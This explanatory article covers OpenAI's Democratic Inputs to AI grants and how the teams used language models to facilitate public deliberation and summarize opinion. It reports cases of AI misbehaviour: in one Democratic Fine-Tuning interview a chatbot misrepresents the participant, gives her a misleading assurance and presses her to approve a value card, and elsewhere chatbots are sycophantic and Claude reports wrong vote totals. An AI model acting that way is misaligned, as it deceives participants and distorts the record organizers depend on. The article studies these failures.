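# Language models as deliberation facilitators in OpenAI's Democratic Inputs projects

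## The grant program and the work its teams gave to language models

OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, launched a grant program called Democratic Inputs to AI in May 2023. It gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to build and test ways for the public to decide how AI systems should behave, such as when a chatbot may give medical advice or how it should answer questions about a public figure's views. Most of the teams used language models, the kind of software that runs ChatGPT, to lead discussions, interview participants, summarize what they had written or draft rules. A human facilitator would do these jobs at a public meeting, so the program also tested how well software can do them.

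Deliberation is discussion in which people hear one another's views and reasons and may revise their own. An opinion poll only records people's views, without this discussion. Facilitation means running a deliberation by moderating, questioning, summarizing and drafting.

### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI's call for proposals, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), required each team to build a prototype, test it with at least 500 participants, publish a report by October 20 and release its code under an open-source license. OpenAI planned to name the winners on July 14, which would give them fourteen weeks to finish.

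OpenAI wanted processes that could run online and scale to large numbers of people, and it conceded that these might lose some of the benefits of meeting in person. It asked applicants how they would stop moderators' biases from influencing the discussion, give unpopular opinions a hearing, and keep out trolls and fake accounts. It considered a deliberation successful if it brought people closer to agreement, or if they still disagreed but understood each other's positions better.

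These demands push a team toward automation. Five hundred people in groups of four make 125 conversations, which require either many moderators or a lot of time. Human moderators also differ from one another. A language model can moderate every conversation at once with the same instructions, although any bias it has will then appear in all of them. OpenAI encouraged this idea by inviting applicants to imagine how AI could improve the democratic process. Moats and Ganguly (2024) point out in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* that the call for applications even sketched a system in which participants vote on statements while a chatbot coaches them to clarify their positions.

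The results would not bind OpenAI, "at least for now". The company wrote that the specific answers mattered less than better methods for reaching them, and that it saw the work as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute. It limited teams to questions about model behavior because it could then compare a model that followed the public's recommendations with one that did not.

### Which teams used a model, and for what

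OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries, and a committee of its employees and outside experts in democratic governance picked the ten teams, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). The division of work below is based on that report, the project list OpenAI (2023) keeps with the teams' code, and the descriptions by Moats and Ganguly.

| Project and team | Task given to a model |
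|---|---|
| Deliberation at Scale (Common Ground, now Dembrane) | Moderating: video calls among three or four people |
| Inclusive.AI (University of Illinois) | Moderating: a chatbot ran group discussions about which values AI should follow |
| Making AI Transparent and Accountable (Rappler, a Philippine news site) | Moderating: online focus groups, alongside in-person groups with human moderators |
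| Democratic Fine-Tuning (Meaning Alignment Institute) | Interviewing: a chatbot asked people for the reasons behind their answers and wrote up the values it found |
| Recursive Public (vTaiwan and Chatham House) | Grouping: sorting related statements by theme |
| Generative Social Choice (Harvard) | Summarizing: reducing many free-text opinions to a short list |
| Collective Dialogues (Remesh) | Drafting: writing policy clauses, which experts then curated |
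| Case Law for AI Policy (University of Washington) | Generating test cases: rewriting a scenario, such as a guest who will not leave an apartment, with details changed along lines that experts chose |
| Aligned (Energize AI) | None described: people took part live and in large numbers, and a "community notes" algorithm evaluated the guidelines |
| Ubuntu-AI (University of Michigan) | None in the discussion: the team was developing an image generator that would credit and pay the African artists whose work trained it |

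A model talked with participants in the first four projects and worked on text they had already written in the next three. Case Law, Aligned and Ubuntu-AI did not use a model as a facilitator. Case Law comes close, because its model widened the range of situations that people were asked to judge.

Moats and Ganguly call almost all of the projects variations on Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote on other people's, and software identifies which statements have wide support. Polis had existed for years before ChatGPT. The teams used language models for parts of the method that had been slow or crude, such as getting participants to explain what they meant or summarizing more statements than anyone could read.

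### What OpenAI reported in January 2024

OpenAI wrote that "across nearly all projects, AI itself played a useful role", and gave customized chat interfaces, speech transcription and data synthesis as examples. The main text didn't measure usefulness or compare a model with a person doing the same job. OpenAI's statement is therefore fair evidence that the tools worked well enough for the teams to finish, but hardly evidence that they worked as well as human facilitators.

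The report said that some participants "felt nervous about the use of AI in writing policy" and wanted to know when and how a process used it. The Deliberation at Scale and Recursive Public teams heard similar caution in roundtables and in work with a municipal government, where people were interested in the technology but wary of how much power to give it and its developers. The Collective Dialogues team found that the public still saw a process as legitimate when it mixed AI steps with human ones, such as a final vote. Some teams found that people recruited online leaned optimistic about AI, and that the optimists were also more enthusiastic about how models behave, so OpenAI probably heard less nervousness than exists among the public.

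OpenAI also described a tension between reaching consensus and representing diverse opinions. A process that must end in one decision tends to favor whatever most people can accept. The Collective Dialogues team kept encountering a small group who thought it was wrong to restrict a chatbot's answers at all, and the majority outvoted them each time.

Two related worries, summary bias and homogenization, do not appear in the main text. Summary bias is a systematic difference between the views people gave and the views a summary reports. Homogenization is the loss of variety when a model turns different views into similar, inoffensive text. Either may remove a minority's view before a vote begins. OpenAI's remark about consensus concerns a related but different problem, since a minority can lose an honest vote even when no model is involved.

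Many teams saw opinions change from one day to the next, so a single round of consultation is a doubtful basis for a lasting rule. Rappler found that readily available speech recognition tools such as Whisper struggled with Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon, three major languages of the Philippines. A summary of a discussion can be no more accurate than its transcript, so these errors affect the people whom such programs find hardest to recruit.

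### The review by Moats and Ganguly

David Moats, of King's College London, and Chandrima Ganguly, of the collective Resist Organize Transform, published the fullest outside review of the program in 2024 and revised it in 2025. They read the call, the ten teams' reports and related publications, looking for what these texts took for granted. They also held five interviews with members of four teams and exchanged emails with two more. Moats and Ganguly found six shared assumptions:

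1. Participation must scale.
2. Its object is a single, general-purpose model.
3. One form of participation will do for everyone.
4. The goal is to extract abstract principles.
5. People should reach consensus on those principles.
6. The participants should be a representative sample.

Much of their evidence comes from teams that departed from the pattern. Ubuntu-AI worked on a specialized model with one community of artists. Inclusive.AI consulted people with disabilities in the United States and people in the global South, giving up statistical representativeness to hear from groups whose views are outnumbered in a general sample. It also found that satisfaction differed between participants who already trusted AI and those who did not, which led the reviewers to suggest that skeptics may need a human moderator. Case Law asked people about particular situations instead of principles, because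 a principle does not specify how to apply it. Recursive Public showed the range of opinions without reducing them to a consensus.

The fourth and fifth assumptions matter most for the use of language models. Moats and Ganguly trace them partly to constitutional AI, a training method in which one model checks another's answers against a written list of principles. A company that trains models this way wants a short list that does not contradict itself. One team told the reviewers that OpenAI preferred statements about what an AI should or should not do. That preference shapes much of the facilitator's job before any discussion starts, because a model instructed to produce principles will also turn stories and complaints into principles.

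The reviewers held a small focus group with teachers in Kolkata, whom they found through personal contacts. They expected complaints about cultural bias, but when ChatGPT wrote a quiz question using the sentence about the quick brown fox, a teacher said that a foreign example was no problem. When ChatGPT swapped in a sentence about Durga Puja, a local festival, the teachers laughed, and the reviewers could not tell whether they were charmed or mocking. They doubted that a model summarizing the transcript would have caught this ambiguity. The teachers worried instead that if ChatGPT gave similar quizzes to schools across the country, students could learn to predict the questions. One informal group proves little about participation in general, but it shows how a fixed list of questions could have missed what concerned these teachers.

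The harshest criticism in the review comes from Marci Harris of the civic technology organization PopVox, whom Moats and Ganguly quote. Harris argued that a process that binds nobody is by definition not democratic, and that these exercises are merely "market research" unless something is at stake.

OpenAI's caveats address part of this criticism. The company had said from the start that these were first experiments, that the results would not bind it and that governments should still regulate AI. The reviewers accept that the program was a pilot and that a company with a profit motive works within limits, but they worry about the precedent it sets. OpenAI itself defined a democratic process as one in which people "ultimately decide on an outcome", and no participant in the pilots decided anything about ChatGPT. By that definition, the teams were testing parts of a democratic process without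 the final decision. Several teams also told the reviewers that OpenAI had left them free to work as they liked but did not seem very interested in their results. This is unsurprising, since OpenAI had announced that the answers mattered less than the methods. Whether "market research" is a fair description depends mostly on what the company did with public opinion afterwards.

### From the grants to the Model Spec

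In January 2024 OpenAI announced a "Collective Alignment" team of researchers and engineers to build a system for collecting public input on model behavior and encoding it into the company's models. In May 2024 OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, which became a target for that input. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (OpenAI, February 2025) describes pilot studies, then under way, in which around 1,000 people reviewed both model behavior and proposed rules.

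OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reported the main result. About 1,000 English readers in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. They did not read the Model Spec. Each person saw 5 to 20 prompts on contentious subjects, ranked four answers to each, explained the ranking, and rated and wrote criteria for a good answer.

Models generated the answers, with three of the four written to cover different opinions about the ideal reply. A "Model Spec Ranker", a model instructed to apply the Spec, then ranked the same answers so that OpenAI could see where the Spec differed from public opinion. The ranker's and the public's rankings matched about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker's earlier training, which included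 data on human preferences, probably influenced how it applied the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the Spec's text.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the gaps into new rules. In one, a model looked for patterns of disagreement, proposed changes to the Spec and kept those that increased the ranker's agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The second method was slower, but the researcher noticed things the automated method missed. In one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to pick up on an indirect hint of suicidal intent.

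OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, deferred others, and declined the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. Some of the proposed changes only clarified wording that participants already agreed with in substance, while others would have altered a principle. OpenAI was less likely to change a rule the higher it stood in the Spec's order of authority. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

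The public did have some influence on the rules, more than the "market research" criticism implies. But the study had dropped deliberation, and people worked alone. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), who released data from the same participants in *CoVal*, explain that nobody else rated the criteria a person wrote. Instead of helping people talk to one another, models now interpreted their answers for the company. OpenAI wrote that better methods would need more time for deliberation, and that a heavily automated process might not offer enough legitimacy.

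CoVal also shows how models condense opinion. After language-model classifiers had removed unusable entries, about 15,000 criteria remained for 986 prompts. Hitzig and colleagues published these in full, along with a core version, made by models with human review, that keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list has one criterion against unrequested religious commentary and another for including relevant Islamic context, but the core version has neither. The two versions predict the crowd's combined ranking of new answers almost equally well, matching it on 75% and 76% of comparisons. Both are therefore similarly useful for estimating the average preference, but the core version, as its makers write, often reflects the dominant perspectives among the participants, and testing it against the combined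 ranking doesn't reveal whose views were left out.

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI credited many changes since the first version to public feedback, including "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs". A group inside OpenAI still gives final approval.

OpenAI made the next large revision on October 29, 2026, when it reorganized the Model Spec around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* opens by saying that smarter models need to understand intentions and values that their instructions leave out. Press accounts of the announcement mention no survey or deliberation behind the change. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) includes only a general promise to keep learning from research, use and feedback. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook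 around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, after publishing the revision, OpenAI is asking people where they disagree with the balance it has struck.

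## Moderating discussions and interviewing participants

Rappler had a language model talk with participants in a typed group chat, Deliberation at Scale did so in video calls, and Democratic Fine-Tuning in private interviews. Inclusive.AI participants talked privately with a chatbot, then with one another in an online forum.

All four teams were trying to get around an old trade-off between the depth of deliberation and the number of people who take part. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), deliberation requires relevant information, a chance to speak and be heard on roughly equal terms, and a focus on the common good. Citizens' juries and other small groups can meet these conditions but reach few people, while referendums and online consultations reach many people in less depth. In 2004 Bruce Ackerman and James Fishkin proposed that the whole United States deliberate face to face,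 in small local groups, a few weeks before a national election. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* points out that mass discussion of this kind becomes far more realistic if an automated moderator can run it well.

### What each format gains and gives up

A typed chat produces its own written record, and participants can read one another's answers. But it favors people who type quickly, and the moderator can't hear participants' tone of voice or see their facial expressions.

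A video call is closest to an ordinary meeting, and in a group of three or four, everyone has time to speak. But participants must all be free at the same time and have a camera and a steady connection, and a model that works from a transcript depends on accurate speech recognition.

In a private interview, nobody has to compete with a louder participant, and the chatbot can use all its questions to explore one person's reasons. But participants don't hear from anyone else, so an interview alone isn't deliberation. Both teams that used interviews added a second step to show people other views.

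### How the teams ran them

Rappler instructed ChatGPT to play "Rai", a focus group moderator, in its chat room, aiDialogue. Rai collected participants' views, summarized the discussion, asked follow-up questions and then suggested rules for how AI should behave. Rappler used small private groups of people with similar demographics, which made it easier to trace a suggested rule back to what someone had written. It also held spoken focus groups with human moderators, partly to include people with less access to technology and partly to see whether people express their views differently in speech and in writing.

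Deliberation at Scale put people into video calls of three or four, where they gave opinions on statements that were mostly their own. Innovation Origins, a technology news site, quotes team member CeesJan Mol as saying that 449 people took part in the final test, held on one Thursday night.

Moats and Ganguly describe the Inclusive.AI chatbot as a moderator of group discussions. The team's own report, by Sharma, Kwon and colleagues, in *Inclusive.AI*, describes a different arrangement, in which the chatbot talked with each person alone:

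1. The chatbot showed an image that OpenAI's image generator, DALL·E, had made from the prompt "A nurse is helping a CEO". It asked whether the person would want the image presented differently, then asked further questions to clear up vague answers.
2. Participants discussed the same subject with other people in a forum. The team suggested topics for anyone who had trouble starting.
3. They voted on whether to keep the image model as it was or change it in one of three ways, such as by tracking each user's preferences. The team took these options from the earlier conversations.

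The 183 participants included people with visual impairments. Half of the participants lived in the United States and half in the global South, in countries such as Bangladesh, India and Pakistan.

Democratic Fine-Tuning recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, and let each choose one of three hard questions to ChatGPT. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another from a parent whose son refused to do his homework, and the third was about what weapons the rioters of January 6, 2021 had used. GPT-4 then interviewed each participant about what ChatGPT should consider when answering.

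People tend to answer such questions with a rule or a slogan, and the interview was meant to find the value behind it. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) define a value narrowly, as a set of things that a person pays attention to when choosing and that matter to the person for their own sake. Someone picking a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend looks for a place that is open and allows an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion reflects a value.

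To identify a participant's value, the chatbot could ask what they pay attention to when making similar choices, what good thing a rule is meant to protect, when they had lived by the value, or what someone they admire would pay attention to. A separate prompt turned the answers into a value card with a title, a one-sentence instruction and a short list of things to attend to. Participants could ask for changes to the card. The software also merged cards that had the same meaning, which left 85 values.

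GPT-4 wrote short stories to show participants other people's values, each about a fictional person who moves from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and judged whether the person had become wiser. The team used these votes to build a "moral graph", a map of which values people consider wiser than others in a given context. The whole process took a median of 15 minutes.

### One interview, from first answer to value card

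Klingefjord and colleagues published one of the abortion interviews in full. The participant began by saying, "Do what Jesus would want you to do," and added that abortion is murder. A language model prompted to score how ideological each opening answer was gave hers the highest score for this question.

The chatbot replied that she seemed to see life as sacred and to follow religious teaching, and asked about a decision she had made on that basis. She answered with a commandment. When it asked again, she said that she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, because she was in college and more concerned about herself. The exchange shows the value of follow-up questions, since a survey would have recorded only that she opposed abortion.

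The chatbot's restatements then became less accurate. It said that she had been torn between her situation and her faith, although she had described no such conflict. She said that she had matured in her faith since then, and that at the time she had been scared and "did not fully consider the full outcome" of her actions. The chatbot summarized this regret as its opposite, a habit of reflecting on the full outcomes of her actions when making decisions.

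She did not comment on this and said the Bible would guide her. The chatbot asked whether consulting the Bible made her more confident and more aligned with her values. She said yes to both, nearly repeating the chatbot's words. The team learned very little from her reply because the chatbot had suggested it in the question.

The resulting card, "Religious Adherence", contained an instruction for ChatGPT to help users adhere to their religious beliefs. It listed feelings of loyalty and blessing, situations in which those beliefs guide decisions, actions that fit the beliefs, and the consequences of not following them. She had never mentioned loyalty or blessing, and the card left out her concern for other people's feelings and her opinion on abortion.

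She immediately spotted another problem. She said the card was right if the user was a Christian, but encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate hers. The chatbot answered that the card was specific to her and "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users". That was misleading, because the goal, according to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, was one model for people of every ideology and culture. She refused again. The chatbot repeated its assurance and asked a third time, now only about her own conversations with ChatGPT. She replied, "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value. The transcript contains no revised card.

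The team placed the participant's card in a part of the moral graph about religion. Participants judged "Faith-anchored personal growth" the wisest value there, and it asks ChatGPT to consider a person's own relationship with faith and conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues treat the interview as a success because it moved from a slogan to something personal that people with other politics could respect. They have a point about the slogan, but the participant also clearly believed that ChatGPT should not support other religions, and her card committed it to supporting all of them. I expect most people would vote against her view, but a facilitator's job is to record it accurately so that they can.

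One transcript cannot show how often this happens. Moats and Ganguly quote another interview from the project in which the chatbot's restatement stays close to what the participant wrote.

### What the teams measured

| Project | Participants | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Rappler | 15 sessions by October 19, 2023, four of them with both human and AI moderators | 95 initial policy ideas; more participants found the human-moderated sessions engaging, meaningful and trustworthy |
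| Deliberation at Scale | 449 in the final test | 602 statements, with confident agreement on 226 |
| Inclusive.AI | 183 | Average ratings out of 7: 6.23 for an enjoyable or meaningful experience, 6.14 for confidence that the team would use contributions appropriately, 5.80 for trust in the process |
| Democratic Fine-Tuning | 500 | 97% reached a value card; 89.1% felt well represented; 71% said the process clarified their thinking |

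These results look good, but most are weak evidence of how well the model facilitates. Sharma and colleagues asked people to rate the whole process, including the forum and the vote. They also ran a randomized experiment, but it varied the voting rules. Some participants ranked the options, while others used quadratic voting, in which each extra vote for the same option uses up more of a voter's credits than the last. Participants rated quadratic voting as fairer. Everyone had access to the chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether it helped.

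In the team's later work with the platform, Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten journalists to establish an expert baseline, then had 114 people use the platform to deliberate about politically sensitive videos. The team has also published its grant-funded research in the journal *Scientific Reports*. Penn State's *Democratic approach to challenge, improve AI tools* gives the number of participants in the published study as 177, slightly fewer than in the original report.

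Deliberation at Scale's figures measure agreement, and people readily agree with bland statements. Mol counted 6,835 opinions across the 602 statements, or about 11 for each, so even confident agreement reflects only a few people's opinions. There is better evidence that taking part affected people's outlook, as OpenAI reported that participants in this project and in Collective Dialogues became more likely to think the public could help guide AI.

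The representation figure from Democratic Fine-Tuning comes closest to measuring the quality of an interview. The team also ran two comparison studies on Polis, each with a representative sample of 300 Americans. Its own process scored higher than Polis on every question relevant to legitimacy, but the two methods differ in so many ways that the interview may not explain the higher scores.

People whose first answers were ideological felt just as well represented by their cards as everyone else. Klingefjord and colleagues infer that the chatbot had found what these people really care about. Another possible explanation is that people readily accept warm, general descriptions of themselves, as they do with horoscopes. The merging of cards gives this some support. There were 85 cards for nearly 500 people, so most of them must have shared a card with somebody else, yet 95% said that their merged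 card represented them well. A stricter test would be to have each person pick out their own card from among several others.

The Meaning Alignment Institute warned that satisfaction would probably fall once moral graphs had real consequences that some people disliked. Its participants had rated the process without having used a model trained on the resulting graph.

### How moderation goes wrong

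Sharma and colleagues found that people expressed more scattered and isolated views to Inclusive.AI's chatbot, while their exchanges with other people on its forum were more considered and contained more conflicting opinions. They suspect sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whoever is talking to them. Such deference is hard to notice because it makes a conversation pleasant. Their explanation is plausible, but the forum came after the chatbot, so the difference could also arise because people had had time to think, or because a forum contains people who disagree. Whatever the cause, an organizer who reads only the chatbot transcripts will underestimate how much disagreement there is. The forum partly makes up for this because other participants raise objections that the chatbot doesn't.

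The religious interview shows that a chatbot can sound agreeable while pressuring a participant. The chatbot thanked the participant six times but kept asking her to approve a card she had objected to. Editing a card only helps if the participant's objections change the text. An organizer could require the chatbot to write any condition a participant states into the card word for word, and have a person review every interview in which a participant has said no.

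The moral graph has a similar weakness on a larger scale. Klingefjord and colleagues designed its stories to make the move from one value to another look like a plausible gain in wisdom, then asked participants whether it was one. They acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people, and suggest replacing the generated stories with real changes of mind from participants' chats.

In a group, a facilitator also has to notice who is being ignored. Innovation Origins quotes a complaint from one person in Deliberation at Scale's final test who got no response from the group and could not tell whether the others saw the answers. Others reported that members of their group had left mid-discussion. A competent human facilitator would have answered the first person and checked on the rest of the group after a departure. Mol considered the test a success, and the complaints don't establish how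 common these problems were.

Speech recognition adds errors that participants can't see. Rappler reported in January 2024 that some of Whisper's mistakes in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon significantly changed the meaning of what people had said. The team had similar trouble with recordings of people whose first language isn't English. These errors arose in the sessions with human moderators, because Rai's participants typed. So even with a good human moderator, automatic transcription can misrepresent participants' views. Typing avoids the problem but excludes people who are more comfortable speaking. A simple safeguard is to read each participant's main points back to them, in the language they used, before the session ends.

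Distrust of AI is hard to fix with better software. In Inclusive.AI, people who trusted AI more, particularly to be fair, also tended to find the voting method and the distribution of votes more suitable, though the correlations were moderate, at about 0.3. More than half of the participants used an assistant such as ChatGPT almost every day, so the high average ratings come from a group unusually familiar with chatbots. Rappler responded to distrust by offering both human and AI moderators, and both speech and typing. This costs more, but it lets people who dislike chatbots take part without using one.

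### Comparisons with human moderators

Of the four teams, only Rappler compared an AI moderator, called Rai, with human moderators. Participants recognized that Rai could reach more people, but more of them preferred the human-moderated sessions, which also made them feel heard. Rappler described this as initial feedback and published no percentages. The human moderators led spoken discussions while Rai led typed ones, so some of the preference may have been for talking rather than typing.

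Google DeepMind's *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) compared AI with human mediators in a much larger study, but on a different task. A model read participants' opinions and criticisms and wrote statements of common ground. The 5,734 participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The model did not have to draw out shy participants or notice when someone had stopped talking. Together, the two results suggest that models, at least those of that period, are more useful for writing up a discussion than for leading one.

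Rappler has kept working on both tools. It told DW Akademie, for *Advancing dialogue with the help of AI*, that Rai now draws largely on Rappler's own website to limit invented facts, and that it is still experimenting with AI-moderated focus groups. Better sources should make Rai more accurate, but participants in 2023 preferred human moderators for reasons other than accuracy.

Models have improved a lot since these 2023 pilots, so Rappler's result is weak evidence about what a current model could do. A newer one would probably ask better questions and mishear people less often, but neither improvement would satisfy someone who objects to a machine running the discussion. Finding out whether newer models change the result would take an experiment that randomly assigns people to a human or an AI moderator, has both groups type or both groups talk, and then asks participants whether the record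 contains what they meant.

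## Summarizing many opinions without losing minority views

After the discussions or interviews, an organizer may have hundreds of written opinions, more than any decision-maker will read. A language model can condense them into an overall summary, a thematic map or a slate.

An overall summary describes participants' views in about a page. It is the easiest to read, but the model determines how much space each view gets, and a phrase like "some participants felt" could mean five people or fifty. A thematic map sorts statements by subject and keeps the original wording and votes, so readers can check it, but it is longer. A slate is a short list of statements that represents the range of opinion in the group. The statements can contradict one another, and each represents a definite share of the participants, so an organizer can test whether the slate is fair. This is hard to do with an overall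 summary.

### Recursive Public's map of ideas

In *Recursive Public* (2023), Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues describe recruiting about 1,000 people into an international group, a youth group and a group in Taiwan. The international group used Polis to produce and vote on 389 statements about priorities for governing AI.

Polis normally groups people who vote alike. That revealed little here, because people who disagree about much else often share broad priorities such as transparency. So the team used a tool called Talk to the City to group ideas instead. Language models, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, extracted the main arguments from the statements. Software then turned each argument into a list of numbers representing its meaning and grouped arguments whose numbers were close. A model wrote a label and a summary for each group. Two labels were almost identical, so the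 analysts replaced them with "Conservationism" and "Techno-environmentalism".

The team hoped that grouping ideas would keep minority opinions visible. Moats and Ganguly write that the project began from a worry that too much emphasis on consensus hides the variety of opinion. They also write that vTaiwan's members use statements to start in-person negotiations rather than to end them.

The published map falls short of this aim. The team included a statement only if more than five people had voted on it and at least 75% of them had given the same answer. This removed 139 of the 389 statements, including every one on which voters were closely split. The map therefore left out any view with 40% support, even though it could include one with 10% support as something most people rejected.

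The team also had Claude summarize the youth group's debate about whether AI should answer questions about rights differently in different cultures. Devine and colleagues found that Claude's summary closely matched their analysts' own, but its vote totals cannot be right. It lists 255 agree and 104 disagree votes for the theme of adapting to local context, but the three statements it quotes in favor of local adaptation together drew 273 agree and 508 disagree votes. A reader who relied on the totals would have thought a contested position was popular.

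### How Generative Social Choice builds a slate

The Harvard team treated the problem as an election in which every possible statement is a candidate. Nobody can rate every possible statement, so Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, have a model answer two kinds of query:

- **The discriminative query** predicts how one person would rate one statement. The model reads the person's written answers and their ratings of a few example statements, then predicts the next rating.
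- **The generative query** writes a statement for a group. It takes a number, r, and looks for the statement whose r-th highest rating within the group is as high as possible. If r is the size of the whole group, the result is a compromise that the least satisfied member can best accept. If r is small, the result suits a few people very well.

Suppose there are n participants and the slate will have k statements, so each statement should represent n/k people. The selection loop works as follows:

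1. Among the people still unrepresented, find the statement whose n/k-th highest rating is as high as possible, and add it to the slate.
2. Predict how each of these people would rate it, assign it to the n/k people with the highest predictions, and remove them from the pool.
3. Repeat until the slate has k statements.

Here is an invented example with six people, two statements to choose and ratings from 0 to 6. Each statement should represent three people.

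| Statement | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Person 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

The third-highest rating is 5 for A, 4 for B and 5 for C. A and C tie, so suppose the loop picks A. It assigns A to persons 1, 2 and 3 and removes them. Among the remaining three people, the third-highest rating is 1 for A, 4 for B and 5 for C, so the loop picks C. Everyone now has a statement they rate 5 or more.

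An organizer who wanted a single compromise would choose B, which has the highest average rating and no rating below 4. But a reader who saw only B would not learn that the group contains two opposed camps.

The loop is designed to satisfy balanced justified representation (BJR), which requires that no group large and united enough to deserve a statement is ignored. A slate satisfies BJR if its statements can be assigned to equal numbers of people, up to rounding, so that no group has a valid complaint. A group has a valid complaint if it contains at least n/k people who all rate some statement, on the slate or not, at or above a certain level and all rate their own assigned statements below that level.

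A slate of A and B would fail because persons 4, 5 and 6 all rate C at 5 or more, and none of them rates A or B that highly. Assigning each statement to the same number of people also prevents a small group from taking more than its share. If two-thirds of participants hold one view, a slate of three statements can't give one statement to them and two statements to the remaining third.

BJR does not guarantee representation for groups smaller than n/k. With a slate of five statements, that threshold is 20% of participants, so a view held by 15% may be left out. A longer slate lowers the threshold but takes longer to read.

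Fish and colleagues proved that the loop always satisfies BJR if the model answers both queries perfectly. The generative query is hard to answer for large groups, because a model can read only so many people's views at once. In contrived worst cases, no process with that limit can guarantee BJR in a reasonable time. But real opinions tend to have some structure, such as varying along a few dimensions like conservative to liberal or religious to secular. When they do, the model can work from random samples whose size doesn't depend on the number of participants, so the method could in principle serve a whole country.

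### The two pilots

The first pilot, described in the 2023 version of the paper, was part of the OpenAI grant. On November 1 and 2, 2023, the team surveyed 100 US residents about how far chatbots should adapt to their users, and GPT-4 helped turn the answers into five statements. The main concerns were privacy, user control and truthfulness. The team then asked 100 other people to rate one statement each, with 20 people per statement. Of these, 75 felt their statement captured their opinion "perfectly" and 18 "mostly". Of the other seven, four did not trust companies to respect users' privacy choices, and three thought the benefits of using all available data outweighed the privacy risks.

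A later version of the paper reports a second pilot from August 2024, with GPT-4o and a harder subject, abortion. Again 100 people supplied their views and 100 others judged the result. Three of the five statements clearly supported abortion rights and one clearly opposed abortion. The fifth expressed discomfort with it but wanted it to be legal in cases of special hardship. The team compared this slate with one from a single plain prompt:

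| Result among the 100 judges | Slate from the full process | Slate from one plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating of the assigned statement, from 0 to 6 | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented | 84 | 78 |
| Felt less than "well" represented | 1 | 3 |

The judges gave these high ratings selectively, since their average across all ten statements was only 2.74. But the full process did only slightly better than the plain prompt. The main American positions on abortion are also very familiar, so this was an easy test of whether a model can find an unfamiliar minority view.

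The two pilots are easy to confuse. For example, *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) describes the project as a study of chatbots but quotes the abortion result. The pilots used different rating scales, so the drop from 93 satisfied people in the first to 84 in the second does not mean that the method got worse.

GPT-4o's predictions of individual ratings in the abortion data were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. When two ratings differed, the model ordered them correctly 86.7% of the time. This accuracy matters more than the average error because the loop depends on the order of the ratings.

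Writing for a group was harder. GPT-4 produced homogenized, "milquetoast" statements when it had to consider many people at once. GPT-4o struggled to identify which people might agree, so the team used clustering software to find like-minded groups and had the model write for each one. An organizer using a general chatbot should probably also cluster participants first and have the chatbot write for each group.

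### Imperfect predictions and length limits

A sequel with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025) by Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, shows how much of the BJR guarantee still holds when the model makes mistakes. Suppose no predicted rating is off by more than β points, and the ratings for a generated statement fall short of the target by at most δ points. The guarantee then rules out a complaint only if the rating gap between the rival statement and the assigned ones is more than 2β + δ points. The researchers also proved that no other process can guarantee a smaller gap.

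Even small errors weaken the guarantee considerably. If predictions can be wrong by one point and the writing is perfect, the permitted gap is two points. In the example above, a slate that gave everyone the compromise B would pass, because nobody rates A or C more than two points higher. GPT-4o's average error was close to one point, so its largest errors must have been bigger. At that level of accuracy, the ratings from real people in the pilots are better evidence than the theorem.

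The sequel also limits the total length of the slate and divides the words in proportion to support. If nine in ten people hold one view, statements of that view get nine-tenths of the words. Two statements of equal length would give the false impression that opinion was evenly split.

Boehmer and colleagues tested their software, PROSE, on three sets of drug reviews and on comments from 41 people in a public consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. It scored higher than four simpler methods on all four datasets. In Bowling Green, its average score was 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 6, against 3.06 for a single prompt containing everyone's comments. But GPT-4o gave these scores, not the people who wrote the comments. To avoid having PROSE score its own output, the researchers used a different prompt for scoring than for building the slates. The two prompts' predictions correlated only weakly,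 so at least one of them must predict people's preferences poorly.

### How minority views get lost

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) distinguishes inclusion bias, which affects whose voices are heard, from hallucination bias, which distorts their positions. A model summarizing public opinion may drop a view or soften it, so that "this will cost me my home" becomes "some concern about housing". It may also misjudge how many people hold a view, as Claude did with the youth group's votes.

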